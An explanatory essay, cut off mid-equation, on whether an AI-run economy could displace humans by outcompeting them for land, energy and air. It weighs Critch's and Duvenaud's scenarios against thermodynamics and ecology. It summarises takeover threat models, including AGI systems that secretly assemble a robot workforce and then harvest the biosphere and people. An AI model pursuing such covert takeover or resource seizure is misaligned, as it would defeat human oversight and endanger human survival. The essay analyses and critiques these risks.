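# Thermodynamic pressure, resource competition and human survival in an economy run by AI

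## The argument and the concepts it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people could lose the land, energy, water and air they live on to an AI-run economy, even if no machine or person sets out to take them. In such an economy, which does not yet exist, AI systems and robots would do nearly all the work and make most business decisions. The argument starts from the physical premise that everything that grows, moves or computes uses matter and energy, and that only a limited amount of either is within reach. If the firms and systems that gather the most keep expanding and nobody can stop them, they eventually use nearly all of it, including the part that keeps people alive. The argument draws on thermodynamics, evolutionary biology and economics, and it has critics on all three grounds.

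Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a detailed version of the argument in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, technology firms sell "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so most give up human control. The automated companies deal fastest with each other, and a cluster of them in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, which Critch calls the production web, comes to supply everything its members need. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and for a while nearly everyone gains because goods are very cheap.

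The low prices also make it hard for regulators to act. Courts judge monopolies largely by whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are better off, so nobody can make a case. The companies have also switched to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are heavily defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then no longer have a reason to please anyone. "Arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen" dwindle until nobody can live. No company in the story intends harm; each is, loosely, maximising production in its own sector.

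Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. He calls the process agent-agnostic because it reaches much the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. In his fastest version, factories build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and starts five more every day until its materials run out. If the materials lasted, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

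The last step of the story, the loss of land, water and oxygen, is the least developed. Critch gives it one sentence and does not say what industrial process would use up the oxygen or how long that would take. In a reply under the essay, a reader who admired it objected that nearly all the earlier steps assume firms make the most efficient change available, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can revolt.

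David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic, described a slower version in an August 2025 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In his scenario, the price of almost everything collapses. People live in something like luxury apartments, with little say over the economy, and for a long time nobody has much reason to take anything more from them. But the machine economy keeps doubling, and trouble comes when that growth makes "some basic resource" scarce again. He suggests this might be land or power, without committing to either.

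A little arithmetic shows why the comfortable period could end abruptly. Suppose machines occupy 1 per cent of the usable land and their share doubles every few years. After five doublings they hold 32 per cent, and two-thirds of the land is still free. Two more doublings would take 128 per cent. (This assumes that land use doubles along with output. It need not, since an economy can also grow by getting more out of each hectare.)

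Interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Duvenaud why machines with the whole solar system to expand into would bother with the last bit of Earth. Duvenaud asked in reply who the deal would be with. He compared people to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might fence off a forest for the monkeys, but if the city grows one household at a time, whoever lives next to the last trees has a good reason to clear them. He also said that keeping humans alive might take very few resources, and that the bad ending is "not a foregone conclusion".

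### The five premises

Neither Critch nor Duvenaud sets the reasoning out as a list, but both stories need the same five premises.

1. All growth and all computation need matter and free energy, and both are finite.
2. Competitors that capture more matter and free energy come to dominate those that capture less.
3. No agent or coalition can hold back the total that the competitors use.
4. An AI-run economy would outbid people for what they need to live, or displace them from it.
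5. Neither the low cost of sparing people nor people's ownership of capital reliably prevents this.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. A treaty that capped total energy use would make premise 3 false and could save everyone even if the other four were true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about 33 per cent. The premises are not independent, though, because stronger pressure between competitors (premise 2) makes it harder to organise any restraint (premise 3).

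Free energy, in premise 1, means the part of a system's energy that can do work, not energy that costs nothing. A pot of hot soup in a cold kitchen has some, because a small engine could run on the difference in temperature. Once the soup has cooled, the energy is still in the room, spread through the air and walls, but no engine can use it any more. An economy's main sources of free energy are sunlight and fuel. Engineers call a closely related quantity exergy.

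Premise 2 requires only an optimising process, not anybody who wants domination. An optimising process is any process that keeps pushing the world towards more of something, whether or not a mind directs it. Duvenaud uses the example of online video. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know what they are making, but those who switch to long educational films lose their audience, so the supply of clickbait grows. A related idea is selection, the change in a population that follows when some variants grow or copy themselves faster than others. For example, a mower cuts tall plants before they set seed but passes over low ones, so after several summers a lawn fills up with daisies that its owner never planted.

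The restraint that premise 3 rules out could come from a treaty, a cartel, a world government or what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. In Critch's version with the adaptable banks, restraint fails when some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies and their economies boom. The stricter countries then loosen their rules too, or fade in importance.

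Premise 4 uses two more terms. A Malthusian limit is the point at which growth has used up the spare supply of a basic resource, so that more for one user means less for another. It is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. A car park reaches a similar point when it is full, and each car that gets in after that keeps another one out.

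Opportunity cost is what a resource would have yielded in its best alternative use. The opportunity cost of keeping boxes in a spare room is the rent a lodger would have paid. Rising opportunity costs could make a Malthusian limit dangerous even to people who use no more than they ever did. A family on an acre of land may need the same food and sunlight as its grandparents, but if the acre could earn a thousand times more with machines on it, the family gives up a thousand times more by staying. Duvenaud points out that property taxes already push older couples out of large houses that younger families could fill. He imagines a society that comes to regard ten or a hundred people as "criminally decadent" for living on an acre whose energy could run millions of virtual minds.

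The argument includes premise 5 because it faces two obvious and good objections. Feeding everybody might take a negligible share of an economy thousands of times larger than today's. People who own the machines could also live on the proceeds without working, although Duvenaud doubts that others would keep respecting the property rights of owners who neither produce nor decide anything.

### Price and habitat

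A village can lose its water because a bottling plant buys up the supply and the price rises, or because a factory upstream pollutes the river. More money would let a villager outbid the bottling plant, but it would help much less with the polluted river, because there is no clean river for sale. The remedy there is a rule against polluting it.

Duvenaud's scenario is mainly about price, because people and machines compete for land and power and the machines can pay more. Critch's ending is mainly about habitat. He chose resources that are critical to people but not to machines. A machine that has no use for oxygen will not bid for it, so the oxygen would have to be depleted as a by-product of something else. Land falls in between, because a factory needs the surface but not the soil.

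Critch's later essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), divides industry into a machine economy and a human economy, which makes the habitat problem easier to see. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves only people and includes health care, farming, education, entertainment and care of the environment. Under this division, the machine economy does not pay for fertile soil or clean rivers. If human spending becomes small enough relative to machine spending, hardly anyone will have a commercial reason to look after either.

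*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even while total output rises. It adds a second mechanism that is partly about price and partly about habitat. Markets might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on, because other business pays better. A person could then have money and still find nobody selling what she needs.

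AI might also seize resources instead of buying them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on economic policy, describes human and AI economies that share a finite planet and may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights and take all the physical capital. A footnote makes an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space. Premise 4 includes "displace" as well as "outbid" because higher incomes would not protect people from seizure.

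### How this differs from one hostile AI

In the more familiar account of AI catastrophe, a single system, or a group of systems acting together, becomes far more capable than its makers and rapidly takes control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the gradual scenarios, also distinguishes the sudden takeover that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe from the slow erosion of human influence.

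The resource argument can apply to thousands of AI systems that each do what their operators ask, because the operators are competing. Teaching AI systems to follow instructions therefore does not solve the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

In the 2024 essay, Critch gives a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the ability to do any mental work a person can) and die out as a result. He gives another 50 per cent to people gradually surrendering the Earth to such systems and dying out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a mixture. That leaves 15 per cent for survival. These figures are his own judgements, based on years of study and private forecasting, not on a model. He also changes the 2021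 story so that some people knowingly accept the outcome, and obedient AI gives them the means to bring it about. He now expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity and to gain power from it, until machines replace them too.

The two accounts sometimes overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one scenario in which a ruling group of AGI systems, built to run companies, secretly assembles a robot workforce. Once the systems no longer need people, they harvest the biosphere, including humans, for building materials and fuel. The killing is deliberate even though the motive is commercial. Duvenaud thinks a mixture is most likely, with a slow decline followed by a coup or other quick seizure of power.

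*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and denies that there is a separate risk. It holds that the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few humans. This objection is strongest against the claim about extinction. If a few hundred families owned everything, life could be dreadful for everyone else, but the families would survive. The argument for extinction therefore has to show that the owners lose their holdings too, which makes it depend heavily on premise 5.

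### What *Gradual Disempowerment* claims about extinction

The paper's central claim is that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures, and that this loss could become effectively irreversible even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems now serve people fairly well largely because they need human work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their effect.

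The wording on extinction is more careful. The outcome "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because the loss would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing "requires substantial resources in global terms". The version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, repeats the sentence in its lay summary. Neither version gives a probability of extinction.

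Kulveit and colleagues also separate relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but lose their say over where the economy goes. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival, and the researchers reserve it for "more extreme scenarios". They conclude that people can still intervene, but acknowledge in their summary that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

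The reasoning Kulveit and colleagues give has a gap. Flourishing may well take substantial resources, but a person can stay alive on a small fraction of them, so the point about resources supports a claim about poverty better than a claim about death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any influence over where civilisation goes, and that depending on AI does not have to lead even to that. To argue that lost influence leads to death, Kulveit and colleagues rely on premise 4, competition for land, energy and raw materials, which they support with a short paragraph and no calculation.

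According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Doom there means the destruction of much of what humanity values. That could happen with billions of people still alive, so his forecast also leaves open whether humans will survive.

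## What thermodynamics says about the use of available energy

Premise 1, that growth and computation need matter and free energy, both of which are finite, is the safest of the five, and standard thermodynamics supports it. Some writers make a much stronger claim, that physics itself drives systems to use up whatever energy they can reach. If they were right, treaties and good intentions would make little difference, and most of the argument would follow from physics alone. But their claim rests on newer proposals, which other physicists dispute.

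### The direction of change and its speed

An economy can run out of free energy, but not of energy. Physicists track the loss with entropy, which rises with the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. When heat Q passes from something at temperature T₁ to something colder at T₂, entropy rises by Q/T₂ − Q/T₁.

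Suppose a large pot of soup at 350 kelvin (77 °C) gives up 1,000 joules to a kitchen at 290 kelvin (17 °C). Entropy rises by 1,000/290 − 1,000/350, or about 0.59 joules per kelvin. A perfect engine running between the soup and the kitchen could have turned about 171 of those joules into work. Multiplying the rise in entropy by the kitchen's temperature also gives about 171 joules, because the rise in entropy and the lost work measure the same loss in different units.

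This sum does not include time. The soup might take half an hour to cool in an open bowl and a day in a vacuum flask, but the total is the same. The second law rules out soup heating itself up from a cold kitchen, but it does not determine how fast hot soup cools.

Chemical fuels can keep their free energy for centuries. Wood and oxygen together hold more free energy than the carbon dioxide and water vapour they would form by burning, yet some Norwegian wooden churches have stood in the open air for more than 800 years. Before wood can burn, some of the bonds in its molecules have to break, which requires an initial input of energy called the activation energy. The rate of a simple reaction is roughly proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy, R is a constant and T is the temperature. The formula does not include the energy that the fire would release. If the activation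 energy is 200 kilojoules per mole, heating the ingredients from room temperature to 1,000 kelvin speeds up the reaction about 10²⁴ times. A match heats a few molecules enough to react, and the heat they release makes their neighbours react too.

The sea is a more extreme case. It contains about 1.5 × 10²⁰ kilograms of hydrogen, and fusing all of it into helium, as the Sun does, would release about 10³⁵ joules, enough to supply humanity's present energy use for well over a hundred trillion years. But hydrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse at a useful rate only in conditions like those in the Sun's core, at about 15 million degrees, so the hydrogen has remained in the sea for billions of years without fusing.

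A barrier protects a store of energy only until somebody finds a way past it. Coal lay underground for some 300 million years before people dug it up and burned it. The second law permitted this all along, but the timing depended on miners, steam engines and prices.

The same rules apply to computation as to growth. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Today's chips release far more. A computer that never erased anything could in principle get below the limit, but it would still take matter to build and energy to correct its errors.

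The word "finite" can describe a fixed stock or a limited flow. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen treated the Earth's resources as a fixed stock of usefulness, and concluded in 1971 that "every baby born now means one human life less in the future". Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) reply in *Beyond fatalism* that the Earth is not a closed box, because the Sun continuously supplies it with energy. Ores and fossil fuels do behave like a stock, but sunlight is a limited flow, and using today's does not reduce tomorrow's. Premise 1 still holds, but for anything that runs on sunlight, the limit is on how much it can use at once, and the supply need not run out.

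### Maximum entropy production

The best developed of the stronger proposals is the principle of maximum entropy production. It concerns systems, such as the atmosphere, that a steady supply of energy keeps away from equilibrium. Such a system may have many possible steady states. According to the principle, it settles into the one that produces entropy fastest, given its constraints.

The principle had its main success in climate science. The Sun heats the tropics more than the poles, and winds and currents carry some of the heat across. Suppose the temperature gap would be 60 degrees if no heat flowed, and shrinks evenly as the flow increases, reaching zero at 100 units. The rate of entropy production is roughly proportional to the flow times the gap. That product is 540 at a flow of 10, where the gap is 54 degrees, and also at a flow of 90, where the gap is 6. It reaches its maximum of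 1,500 at a flow of 50, which is the flow the principle predicts. Garth Paltridge and others used calculations like this, with more realistic numbers, to make useful predictions about real climates.

Even where the principle works, it predicts a balance, because a flow of 100 would leave no temperature difference to drive the wind. Merlo and Barandiaran make this point against people who read the principle as a forecast of ever-rising energy use. They add that the principle works for the atmosphere partly because gases form and dissolve structures easily. A country with forty-year-old power stations and a planning system changes much less easily.

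Roderick Dewar tried to derive the principle of maximum entropy production from statistics in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production and self-organized criticality* (2003). He considered every path that a system's particles could take over a period of time. He then assigned probabilities to those paths by assuming as little as possible beyond the known starting distribution of matter and energy and the average amount of each that crosses the system's boundary. From these probabilities he derived the principle as the rule that determines which steady state a system settles into.

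Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach to the study of non-equilibrium steady states*, objects to the starting point of Dewar's method, which gives equal probability to any two paths with the same initial conditions and the same average flows. Paquette tests this on a tiny particle jostled by the molecules around it. The particle starts and ends at rest on two paths, but it barely moves on one and reaches a high speed on the other. Neither path involves a net exchange of energy, so Dewar's method treats them as equally likely. The standard equation for such particles makes the faster path much less likely, and increasingly so as the peak speed rises.

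Other critics accept the starting point but find faults in later steps. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, argues that Dewar's 2003 derivation leads to *minimum* entropy production close to equilibrium, and that the main derivation in a 2005 paper works only close to equilibrium. Economies are far from equilibrium. *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007) concludes that the version of the principle used by climate scientists has some experimental support in that regime but "might be wrong in most interesting cases", such as turbulent flows.

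Dewar himself later presented the principle as a method of inference, in which a failed prediction means that the modeller has left out a constraint. Modellers can use the principle to find missing constraints, but they can't use it to predict what an economy will do next, because no failed prediction would count against it.

Rod Swenson, who proposed a general law of maximum entropy production, illustrated it with a heated house in winter. Heat leaks slowly through the walls, but if a window is open, most of it leaves that way. Merlo and Barandiaran ask what opened the window. A temperature difference, however large, does not open a window, and people build houses to keep heat in. A principle for identifying the fastest available route does not explain which routes are available, and that is most of what people would want to know about an economy.

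Axel Kleidon, who studies the Earth as a thermodynamic system, asks how much work each natural process can do before it wears down the difference (in temperature, for example) that drives it. He thinks the planet as a whole does the most work when it is cool, absorbs sunlight strongly, and cycles water and nutrients vigorously. Merlo and Barandiaran find this hopeful, because if the most active Earth is one rich in life, burning fossil fuel disrupts the trend toward greater activity rather than continuing it. They also cite Kleidon's observation that solar panels can add to the free energy available on Earth, whereas wind turbines draw on motion that the water cycle depends on.

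The hope may fail because solar panels can supply extra energy without any of it going to people. An economy that covered farmland with panels might get more work from the land than farming did, while growing no food on it.

### Dissipative adaptation

Jeremy England, then a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different mechanism in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). It applies to groups of particles that an outside force keeps pushing, such as molecules under a bright light. How likely such a group is to end up in one arrangement rather than another depends on the energy of each, the barriers along the way, and how much work the particles absorbed and gave off as heat during the change. A particle that absorbs a large push can get over a barrier, lose the energy as heat and then have too little left to get back. Over time the group can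 come to look as if somebody had designed it to absorb energy from that force.

The result favours the more dissipative history only if energies and barriers are about equal, and in real systems they rarely are. Pushing a system can also have the opposite effect. A ball on a shaken egg tray tends to end up in the hollow where the shaking disturbs it least, because it keeps leaving the others. Similarly, in a 2021 paper in *Science*, Pavel Chvykov, England and others confined small robots with flapping arms inside a ring and found that they spent much of their time in orderly patterns in which they knocked each other about relatively little. Which effect dominates depends on the system, so dissipative adaptation can occur under suitable conditions, but it does not show that matter in general tends to take in more energy.

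An earlier result of England's, from 2013, seems more relevant to competition because it deals with things that copy themselves. It sets a minimum on the entropy produced in making one copy:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. Readers usually take this to mean that anything that multiplies fast and lasts long must dissipate a lot of energy.

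Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general physics but argues that this reading of the formula is wrong. He extends the bound from one replicator to a population of n, which adds a term, ln n, to the right-hand side. That term grows without limit as the population grows, while the entropy produced per copy stays finite, so the growth and decay rates cannot both stay fixed. This is because turning back into ingredients is growth run in reverse, and if existing copies speed up the forward reaction, they must also speed up the reverse one.

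Real organisms avoid the contradiction because they do not decay into their ingredients. A dead bacterium leaves waste, and no general law connects the rate at which bacteria die with the energy they spend on dividing. Kolchinsky calculates that one division of the gut bacterium *E. coli* produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ of entropy, in the units of the formula. With the real death rate, the bound requires at least 7.6, which is less than the dissipation from splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. The bound is correct, but about 50 billion times too low to be useful to a biologist. For some molecules the bound could fail. England assumed that a self-copying strand of RNA breaks down into waste faster than it reverts to its ingredients, and estimated that the breakdown takes four years. At high concentrations of one by-product, however, experimenters have seen RNA revert at about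 a minute per unit of the chain.

*Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives another bound, for replicators in an open system where constant dilution keeps them in check and selection operates. But every bound of this type gives only the minimum energy needed for copying, and does not push anything to use more. Any such push would have to come from competition, which is premise 2.

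### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer at Duke University, applies thermodynamics to civilisation as a whole. He uses the word technosphere for the network of the world's people and their artefacts, including farm soils, armies, computers and legal treatises. Merlo and Barandiaran quote his conclusion that an "increasing rate of energy use is not something humans can ultimately control". On this view, treaties to limit fossil fuels are "rules made to be broken".

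Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, argues that the network grew without an overall plan and can behave in more ways than anyone trying to control it knows about or could regulate. He adds that every lasting system must secure energy, and that this one rewards its human parts for helping or compels them to help. His thermodynamic argument is that when energy is plentiful, there are more ways for energy use to rise than to stay level.

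He develops that claim in a chapter of *Beyond the Second Law* (2014), edited by Dewar, Lineweaver and colleagues. One of his examples is Jevons' paradox, the claim that using a fuel more efficiently can raise total consumption because it makes new uses affordable. Haff acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of efficiency raising total consumption. In *Behavioral Thermodynamics Part 1*, a popular essay with a similar outlook, Hagens says that global energy efficiency has improved by 36 per cent since 1990 while consumption has grown by 63 per cent. These figures fit the paradox, but they would also fit if population and incomes grew for other reasons and efficiency kept consumption lower than it would otherwise have been.

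Counting the ways that energy use could rise has the same problem that Paquette found in Dewar's derivation. The number of options matters only if they are about equally likely. For example, most drivers stay on the road, even though there are far more ways to drive off it than to stay on it.

Haff's chapter gives an even better reason for doubt when it discusses a layer of fluid heated from below. Haff shows that somebody who applied maximum entropy production blindly, without knowing how the fluid moves, would predict an infinite flow of heat, or as much as the laboratory's power supply could deliver. In fact, a thin, slow-moving layer at each plate limits the flow. He says price plays the corresponding role in an energy market, where it matches the amount producers will sell to the amount consumers will buy. Taxes and regulations help determine the price, and if a tax can change the flow,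 people have some control over it, at least for a while. Haff argues that such constraints tend to loosen over the long run. He may be right, but that is a forecast about politics, and he describes maximum entropy production itself as a "hypothesis or conjecture". Jenkins (2005), in *Thermodynamics and economics*, likewise applies the principle to economies subject to the available technology and "the nature of political control".

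Haff thinks that human well-being needs ever more energy, but he also thinks that no system can keep accelerating its energy use for ever, and he does not recommend endless growth. For the short run, he suggests a compromise in which people support higher energy use but steer it towards medicine or removing carbon from the air. His work gives good reasons to expect that restraint will be difficult, which is relevant to premise 3. It does not establish that restraint is physically impossible, and the steering he suggests is itself a form of control.

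### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants faster technological progress, above all in AI. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author known as bayeslord draw on the same line of physics as England. They argue that matter under a flow of energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and dissipate more of it. They count life as one such form, and intelligence and markets as more effective ones. They recommend following this "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow, find more free energy and use it. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life as the form that intelligence should take.

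Even if physics makes growth in energy use likely, it doesn't follow that people should promote it. Iron tends to rust and bodies tend to age, but nobody takes this as a reason to speed up either process. If physics guarantees the growth, nobody needs to promote it, and if people can choose otherwise, they need a reason to choose growth besides its likelihood. Verdon and bayeslord do offer other reasons, including the wealth that technology has produced and the dangers of concentrating power over it. Those reasons should be argued on their merits, since thermodynamics doesn't strengthen them.

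Dissipation is also an odd measure of success. Nearly all the sunlight that lands on a desert turns into heat within moments, without life or machines. Painting the sand black would make it absorb more light and produce more entropy. Someone who cares about minds, art or discovery has to value what happens to energy before it becomes heat, which the amount of entropy produced does not measure.

Supporters of e/acc and people who fear an AI-run economy can agree on the forecast and disagree only on whether to welcome it. The e/acc essay gives human bodies no special standing, so the future it advocates could be fully realized without any people in it.

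### The share of sunlight that life uses

Plants convert little of the sunlight they receive into chemical energy, which suggests that physics does not push living things to use all the available energy. According to Merlo and Barandiaran, photosynthesis converts less than 1 per cent of solar radiation. A rough calculation for the whole planet gives a lower figure. Christopher Field and colleagues estimated in 1998 that plants and algae fix about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year, after subtracting what they use themselves. At about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, that is 130 trillion watts, or about 0.15 per cent of the roughly 90,000 trillion watts of sunlight that reach the surface. The share is perhaps twice that if it includes what the plants and algae use themselves.

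Kleidon argues that gas exchange, not light, limits photosynthesis. A leaf has to take in carbon dioxide through its pores and loses water vapour through the same openings, and the air can carry these gases to and from the leaf only so fast. Plants may be working close to that limit while most of the light goes unconverted.

After a few billion years of evolution, more than 99 per cent of the sunlight is still chemically unused, which is strong evidence against any general drive to capture all available energy. But this is little reassurance about machines. Solar panels already avoid a barrier that limited evolution, because they need no carbon dioxide. A good commercial panel turns more than a fifth of the light that hits it into electricity.

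### Searches for civilisations that use most of a star's light

Other civilisations, if there are any, would provide a second test. A civilisation can't destroy the energy it captures, so one that surrounded its star with collectors would have to give that energy off as waste heat. If the collectors were at about room temperature, the heat would be brightest in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths near 10 micrometres. From far away, the star would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Astronomers call such a shell or swarm of collectors a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested searching for them in 1960.

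The G-HAT survey applied the idea to whole galaxies. Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues (2015) used data from NASA's WISE infrared space telescope to examine about 100,000 galaxies, and checked the reddest by eye. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the infrared for the share to exceed 50 per cent, and dust around newly forming stars could also produce that infrared light.

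Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks at individual stars in our galaxy. In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues combined WISE data with measurements from the European satellite Gaia. They calculated that, of about 270,000 stars within about 330 light years, fewer than one in 50,000 could have a room-temperature Dyson sphere that absorbed 90 per cent of the star's light. In 2024 they searched about five million objects for less complete spheres, using filters and a neural network to remove dust clouds and blurred images. Seven candidates remained, all small red stars with more infrared light than the team could easily explain.

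No candidate has been confirmed, and later work has weakened the case for several of these. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion reported in 2024 that three of the seven lie very close in the sky to radio sources, probably distant, dusty galaxies whose infrared glow blends with the star's. In 2025 they used sharper radio images to identify the source near one of the three as the active core of a galaxy, powered by a black hole. The other four have no radio source to explain them, but a dusty galaxy that is faint at radio wavelengths could produce the same effect.

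If the survey would have detected every galaxy whose starlight was almost entirely in use, finding none in 100,000 means, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies are in that condition. Galaxies do not ordinarily end up that way, possibly because technological civilisations are extremely rare, because they die early, because interstellar expansion is harder than it looks, or because they restrain themselves. Only self-restraint would count against the argument about AI, and the surveys cannot distinguish it from the other explanations. They would also miss waste heat much colder than the telescopes can detect.

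The surveys are even less informative about the fate of a single planet. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine economy could use all of that light, leave none for people, and still be far too faint for any of these searches to detect.

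## When natural selection favours heavy resource use

Premise 2, which depends on competition as well as physics, is that competitors that capture more matter and free energy come to dominate those that capture less. Bacteria, yeast and algae are good organisms for testing this because they cannot plan, make agreements or deliberately save resources for later, and they breed so fast that an experimenter can watch one type replace another within days. The results support part of the premise. Competition tends to draw a shared resource down to a low level, but the winner is often the organism that can live on the least, and the most wasteful one wins only in certain conditions.

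### The maximum power principle

The idea that evolution raises energy use goes back to the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka. His *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) starts from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things struggle above all for available energy, an older term for free energy. A species that is better than its rivals at capturing this energy and turning it into survival and offspring will spread. At first it only diverts energy from the others. But if some energy is still unused, a species that can tap it will also spread, which raises the total flow of energy through living things.

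The flow can also rise without more living matter if the matter turns over faster. Lotka calculated that American farms of his day grew enough food for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year instead of once, the same fields could feed twice as many people, with no more plants growing in them at any one time.

Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximise this flow "so far as compatible with the constraints", though he admitted that he did not yet know what those constraints were. He attached two conditions that popular accounts often omit. The tendency lasts only while unused energy and matter remain, and selection can work only on the variants that happen to arise. In an addendum, he discussed the biologist J. Johnstone's view that selection among animals weeds out waste. Lotka was not fully convinced, but he agreed that the most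 economical organism has the advantage when the energy supply is fixed. When the supply can grow, economy still helps, but between two equally economical species, the one better at tapping new sources should win.

In *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle* (1922), Lotka suggested that selection could help determine which of the events permitted by thermodynamics will happen. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, warns against reading this as a law about entropy. Lotka's principle becomes a version of maximum entropy production only under strict extra conditions, and under different conditions it becomes a principle of *minimum* entropy generation.

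The American ecologist Howard Odum developed Lotka's idea into what he called the maximum power principle. He and Richard Pinkerton argued in a 1955 paper that natural systems tend to run at the efficiency that maximises useful power, which is the rate of energy intake multiplied by the share of that energy that does useful work.

Consuming energy faster does not always increase useful power, as a battery driving a motor shows. If a share e of the battery's energy reaches the motor and the rest heats the battery, the motor's power is proportional to e(1 − e). This product is only 0.09 at 90 per cent efficiency, because the current is small, and it peaks at 0.25 at 50 per cent efficiency. Short-circuiting the battery would drain it twice as fast as running it at this peak, but the motor would get no power. An organism that worked like the battery would produce the most useful power when it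 wasted half its energy, and less if it wasted a larger share.

Hagens, who follows Odum in calling the principle a "fourth law", infers that if evolution has selected for power, it has also selected for waste. The battery example shows that this is right only up to a point. Hagens also cautions that the principle describes a probable outcome, not a law. Bacteria deep in rock may make up a fifth or more of all life, by some estimates, and it is not clear that they maximise power at all.

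In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that selection maximises a narrower quantity, the energy an organism can expect to have for growth and reproduction. The total available to a set of interacting organisms is roughly constant, so one can gain only if another loses. He also thought that over short periods selection mostly favours the strategy with the highest average return, but over long periods it favours the one with the least bad worst case. For example, a desert plant that keeps some of its seeds dormant grows less in a wet year, but it still has descendants after a drought.

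In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, a modern introduction to Lotka's work, Bettencourt says that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But physics alone does not guarantee that organisms that harvest more energy sustain larger numbers. They do so only if they use the energy about as well as their rivals do. If one strain captures twice as much energy as another but makes only a third as many cells from each unit, it ends up with two-thirds as many cells.

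In *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments* (2008), John DeLong examined published laboratory experiments to see whether competition between two species led to the outcome with the highest power. It did, which supports Lotka. But the principle concerns the power of a whole population, and a population can use a lot of energy because it contains many organisms that each use little. The result therefore does not show that individuals that use more energy outcompete those that use less.

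### The R* rule

A simple model shows more exactly who wins when one resource is in short supply. Microbiologists often grow cells in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh nutrient solution drips while the mixture flows out at the same rate. Each hour a fraction D of the contents washes out, cells included. Let R be the concentration of the scarce nutrient. A species grows at the rate

mR/(K + R)

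Here m is its fastest possible growth rate, and K is the nutrient level at which it grows half that fast. The population is steady when growth equals loss, so mR = D(K + R). Solving for R gives the level at which the species can just persist:

R* = KD/(m − D)

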